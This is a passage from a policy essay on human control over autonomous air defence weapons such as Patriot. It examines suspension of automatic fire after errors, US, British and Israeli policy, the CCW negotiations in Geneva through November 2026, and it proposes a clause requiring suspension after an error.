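The commander in the fourth case can affect only the shots after the first wrong one. If a fault causes a wrong shot every ten minutes and the commander takes 25 minutes from the first one to notice and act, there will be three wrong shots. Acting faster can reduce that to one at best. The reasons for human control all apply equally to the first shot. The law requires precautions in each attack, relatives will ask who is responsible for the first death, and the first crew's lives matter as much as the next crew's.

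A commander who relies on suspending automatic fire after an error is in effect using the first victims to test the weapon. The first shot needs another form of control, either a person with enough time and information or limits that make a wrong shot very unlikely. A battery facing ballistic missiles may have to rely on limits, such as keeping friendly aircraft away. In that case, the commander should say openly that nobody controls the individual shot and be accountable for the decision to accept that.

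The power to suspend automatic fire matters most after a wrong first shot, because the commander then knows that the system has made an error. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain tracing with a drunk driver, who is responsible for a crash because of the earlier choice to drink before driving. If a commander leaves automatic fire on after an error without a good reason, responsibility for the next wrong shot likewise traces back to that choice. This narrows Sparrow's responsibility gap and places the blame on a person who had time to think, rather than on an operator who had two seconds to decide.

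Wood's own account supports the same conclusion. He allows unsupervised weapons because users can reasonably foresee what the weapons will do. After an error that nobody can explain, users are less able to foresee this, and the limits they set may no longer confine the weapon as they expected. They should tighten the limits or suspend automatic fire until they understand the weapon again.

Suspending automatic fire can protect even the first victim if commanders also act on earlier warnings, such as the false missile tracks that appeared in Kuwait before the 2003 invasion.

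## National and international rules on human control

The commanders who restricted Patriot in 2003 were acting on their own judgement. Governments have since written or drafted several sets of rules on autonomy in weapons. These rules usually do not require a person to approve each shot. Some require that a person be able to stop it, and they usually require little after an error.

### The Pentagon's directive

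The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. A presidential memorandum ordered an update in June 2026. That update is overdue, and the Pentagon's directives website still has the January 2023 version.

The directive sets more requirements for stopping a weapon. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. Its controls must show trained operators what the system is doing and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, add the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed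 systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". But only weapons in the operator-supervised category have to let a person step in during an engagement, so operators of other autonomous weapons may be able to switch them off only before launch or between attacks.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. In the first review, the officials check that the design allows for human judgement, accounts for risks to non-targets and has a realistic test plan. In the second, they check the training, the test results and the legal review. They also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour that appears in service. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive both reviews if there is an urgent military need.

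It is unclear how often anyone has used this process. Human Rights Watch quotes a 2019 congressional report that found no weapon known to have gone through it. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems.

The directive exempts many air defence weapons from the senior review. The exemption applies to operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that they target equipment and not people. It clearly fits a Patriot battery in automatic mode at an air base, but fits one protecting a city less clearly, since it covers installations and platforms.

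The exemption has a sensible basis, since these are familiar weapons with an urgent job, and the ordinary requirements for testing, training and human judgement still apply to them. But they also have the best-documented record of shooting at friendly aircraft, and the restriction to equipment gives a pilot little protection because a fighter jet counts as equipment even with a crew inside.

The directive's rules on retesting come closest to a rule about errors. Once a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, any further change must be tested to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features. Some changes may require a new test of the whole system. A weapon that has had a senior review needs another if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially. The armed services must also watch for changes in the design or the environment that call for more testing.

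A change triggers all of these duties, but an error by itself does not. If a battery shoots down a friendly jet on Monday and engineers install a software correction on Friday, the directive requires tests of the correction but sets no rule for how the battery should fight in the meantime. If the engineers decide the software needs no correction, there may be nothing to test.

A lawyer could try to derive a duty to suspend automatic fire from another requirement in the directive, that commanders use a weapon in a manner consistent with its design, testing and approval. A wrong shot may reveal conditions that the testers never covered. This reading is reasonable, but a commander under missile attack is unlikely to reach it unaided. The directive also warns that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets", which a commander could cite as a reason to keep automatic fire on.

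### Congress, a new command and a dispute with a supplier

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed putting parts of the directive into law. Its draft of the annual defence bill would require that people be able to supervise autonomous weapons and intervene in or terminate their operation, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The weapons would need a fail-safe that allows manual control and would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The bill would also forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

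A general requirement for supervision and intervention would go further than the directive, which permits unsupervised weapons. How much further depends on whether an operator would need a working link to the weapon after launch. The committee probably did not intend a ban, because it largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The bill would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be its most useful provision for preventing friendly fire, but only if someone is required to act on the entries. The Arms Control Association does not mention such a requirement in its description of the bill.

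The Pentagon's operational test office, which would have to check that the weapons work as expected, faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds. The committee approved these provisions in June, which is the last confirmed step. They become law only if both chambers pass them and the president signs the bill.

The Pentagon is trying to field autonomous weapons faster. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon intends to name a commander by 7 January and have the command working by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers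 if Congress does not pass legislation.

The mission in the memo is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns errors or safety. Still, one headquarters could be well placed to warn every service about a fault in shared software. It would also have a reason to delay the warning, because a suspension would slow the programme it was set up to accelerate.

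Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to set its own limits by asking for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.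 The rulings concerned security and free speech, so neither adds a rule on who must approve a shot.

### Britain and Israel

Britain's policy has moved somewhat away from the 2013 promise that weapons would "always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. A British commander who chose the area, the period and the class of target could therefore meet the standard without being able to approve or stop any particular shot.

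British diplomats explained the reasoning in Geneva in the late summer of 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of the debate, records the British delegate arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that may be needed to comply with the law, along with testing, software limits and military organisation. In the British view, people must make the legally important judgements, and all these controls then carry them out. Focusing too much on one moment in a weapon's life, such as the last seconds before a shot, could mean overlooking the rest.

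That is a fair description of how air defence works, but it makes the standard hard to fail. If nearly any set of limits and procedures can count as human involvement, the policy needs a way to test whether they work. A wrong shot is some evidence that they don't, but the policy's passage on weapons does not cover that case.

Israel's delegate took a firmer position at the same meeting, saying that existing law is sufficient for every weapon with autonomous capabilities. The delegate said people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits, the planning of a mission and the decision to activate it, and that none of this implies continuous supervision. Israel objected to a draft sentence that might have required a person to determine that each use would be lawful. It wanted the text to focus on the lawful result and leave the decision-making process open.

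Israel also opposed a rule that only a person could authorise changes to a weapon's mission. Its delegate argued that lawful software updates may take place within limits that people set in advance. On this view, a state may require approval, a veto or a pause after an error, but the law does not oblige it to require any of them.

### The text negotiated in Geneva

The widest negotiations take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has five protocols on particular kinds of weapon, including blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, drafted "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

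The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. In another United Nations transcript, In den Bosch later said that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for. On that reading, a Patriot battery with an automatic mode would probably count even when its crew approved every shot.

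The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) singles out one rule in the draft of July 2026, a ban on using these weapons where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law of war requires. The draft also called for human judgement and control, tests in realistic and varied conditions, and adequately predictable and reliable selection of targets. Its practical measures include assurance that only a human can change the system's targets and mission, and the ability to deactivate or neutralise the system (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

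The Red Cross delegate explained that measures such as the ability to deactivate a weapon require that users can act, "not that they necessarily do". Not all states agreed that the measures were obligatory. The Red Cross and Egypt thought that every autonomous weapon needed all of them. Israel, South Korea and the United States treated them as tools from which a state could choose, and Canada also thought that the right measures depend on the context.

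The sharpest disagreement about stopping a weapon was over an Irish proposal that people must keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore's delegate objected that in air defence, a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully if threats arrive within seconds, and that demanding constant control contradicts the idea of autonomy.

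Norway replied that the sentence did not demand constant control. If the law requires a person to make a judgement at some point, that person must be able to apply it to the weapon at that point. Norway was worried that a state might treat one decision before activation as enough, even though circumstances could change afterwards. Pakistan made the related point that a commander may act with great care and still have no means of restraining the weapon.

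Norway's interpretation resolves most of Singapore's objection. Under it, nobody has to judge each missile in a raid, but someone must be able to act if a pilot radios that the battery is shooting at friendly aircraft. The Irish wording could have been clearer on this point, and Norway offered an amendment that referred to reassessment when circumstances change.

Norway, Nigeria and the Red Cross also wanted to restore a limit on the number of engagements, which the chair had dropped. Norway suggested requiring a person to reauthorise the weapon once it reached the limit. With a limit of four, a battery facing 14 missiles would need three new authorisations during the raid. Unlike a suspension, such a limit works even when nobody has noticed an error. It would not have saved Lieutenant White, because the first launch brought down his F/A-18.

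The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. The phrase "human judgement and control" had become "control and human judgment". Israel had feared that the old phrase suggested continuing control over a weapon in operation, while Pakistan feared that the new one would let readers think a machine could exercise the control. The deletions mattered more than this rewording. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying a Washington Post investigation, reports that the United States and Russia forced out key safeguards, including a requirement that people review targets selected by AI.

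The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records opposite views of the result. In den Bosch called it monumental. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, but still thought the text solid enough for treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reached a similar judgement. Turkey agreed to the report on the understanding that it created no new legal standard and did not require constant human control.

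### The case for existing law and the case for a treaty

States that prefer existing law point out that the law of war already applies to every weapon. An army that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians when using an autonomous weapon may not use it. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It thinks autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. It also considers human control important, but thinks each state should decide what form it takes.

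The best argument for this position is Israel's point about results. A rule that fixes who must decide, and when, could prohibit a weapon that kills fewer civilians than the alternative. It could also become outdated quickly, since rules written for an operator at a console would suit Patriot but might make no sense for a swarm of small interceptors.

Turkey also objected on grounds of consent. Like the United States and Israel, it has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it did not want to take on the protocol's duties through a text that used the word "must". A state has the right to refuse a treaty, and it has reason to be careful with a "clarification" that other governments may later cite against it.

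Supporters of a treaty reply that existing law places duties on people and states but leaves open what those people must do once a machine selects the targets. In den Bosch told Reuters, in an article carried by ThePrint, that some states see gaps in accountability that only new rules can close. Austria argued that without new rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way. Interpretations already differ in the Geneva debate, where Norway and Israel both claim to be describing current law. Norway thinks the duty of constant care can require a fresh assessment after activation, while Israel thinks measures taken beforehand can be enough.

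The Red Cross wants rules that go beyond current law. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon could reliably spare wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire these weapons. Against objects, it would allow autonomous weapons to attack only things that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. This would exclude a civilian bus, which is a lawful target while it carries troops in the morning but may be full of civilians when the weapon finds it in the afternoon.

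The two sides disagree less about air defence than their slogans suggest. The Red Cross accepts that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon, only control over its effects in a particular attack. Its proposed limits on targets would leave automatic missile defence lawful, because missiles are military by nature. The two sides disagree mainly about weapons that search for people or vehicles, and about whether states should have to accept common limits at all.

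If current law already requires what treaty supporters want, a treaty with the same requirements should add little burden for law-abiding states. Opponents can answer that a badly worded treaty would restrict the states that obey it and leave the others free. That is a good reason to draft carefully and to include the main military powers, but a weaker reason not to negotiate, since nobody can judge a treaty's wording before it is written.

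### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. In 2025 a draft resolution of the UN General Assembly had urged them to finish it "with a view to future negotiations". By August 2026 more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups.

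Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Some of the states counted as open to negotiating were quite reluctant, but the proposal clearly had majority support.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and held up formal negotiations all week. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany spoke of an "international instrument" instead of a protocol.

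*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed during the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his verdict on the result is predictable, but his account of the drafts is detailed. On Friday afternoon the text proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol". This became a protocol, then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed.

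The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will do the work in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only at the end whether the result is a binding protocol. The Swiss president of the conference called the agreement a significant step forward. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, said the glass might be half full or half empty. The Red Cross regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate.

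The words "by consensus" may matter more than the difference between "elaborate" and "negotiate", because they allow any member, including Russia and the United States, to block a binding text in 2028. Løvold concludes that states that want a binding text will have to negotiate it in another forum. States did this for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could include much stricter rules on human control, but the United States and Russia have joined neither of the earlier two and would probably stay out of this one.

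### The missing rule on errors

The directive does not require suspending automatic fire after an error, and the published accounts of the Senate bill and the Geneva text mention no such requirement.

| Rules | Must a person approve each shot? | Must a person be able to stop it? | What must happen after an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | No | Only for operator-supervised weapons | Tests of any later change to the weapon |
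| Senate committee's bill | No | Yes | An entry in an incident repository |
| British policy | No | Not always | No specific duty |
| Israeli position | No | No | No specific duty |
| Geneva text | No | The July draft called for the ability to deactivate, but states disputed how binding this was | No specific duty |

The Geneva draft's section on accountability states that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Stop Killer Robots welcomed this in its *Statement on Box V* (2026). The section helps to settle who is responsible for a wrong shot, but it does not cover what the battery should do immediately afterwards.

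Commanders can already suspend automatic fire, and did so in 2003. A written rule would make the decision faster and less dependent on who is in charge. It would also protect an officer who stops a weapon and turns out to be wrong, because the officer would have been following an order.

Any such clause would need to specify the suspension's scope, fallback mode, trigger, authority and end condition. For the trigger, it could use the directive's term "unintended engagement", defined as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. That definition covers accidental attacks on friendly jets but not near misses or unexplained losses, so a drafter would have to add both.

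The trigger should also include shots that a person approved based on the system's label. A rule limited to automated engagements would not have covered the loss of the Tornado, because its crew very probably died in an approved shot. The broader rule would have applied to Patriot ten days before the F/A-18 was shot down.

Whether the clause would have saved Lieutenant White depends on its exception for ballistic missiles. Without one, a battery could be forced to rely on human approval in the middle of a mass attack, which few armed forces would accept. But if ballistic missiles were always exempt, Patriot could still have fired at the F/A-18, which it was treating as a ballistic missile. The exception should therefore apply only if the commander has evidence that the fault does not affect that class of target. In March 2003 the evidence suggested that it did, since crews in Kuwait had been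 reporting false ballistic missile tracks for weeks.

A national clause could read as follows. After an unintended engagement or a near miss involving the system's identification of a target, the unit immediately requires human approval for that class of target and preserves its records. Theatre command warns every unit with the same software and decides within a day whether to extend the requirement to them. Automatic fire may continue against a class of target only if the commander records evidence that the fault does not affect it and that approval would be too slow. Full automatic fire resumes after independent testers have reported, and theatre command reviews the requirement weekly until then.

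An international version would have to require less, because no state will announce which of its batteries are in automatic mode, and outsiders could not check. But a treaty could oblige each state to have a procedure for suspending automatic fire, to keep the records that an inquiry needs, and to warn other countries that operate the same weapon. Singapore's objection would not apply, because commanders would decide after a shot instead of during one. Russia's view that states should choose their own forms of control is compatible with a duty to choose one, although a government that refused the words "prohibitions and restrictions" might also refuse this duty.
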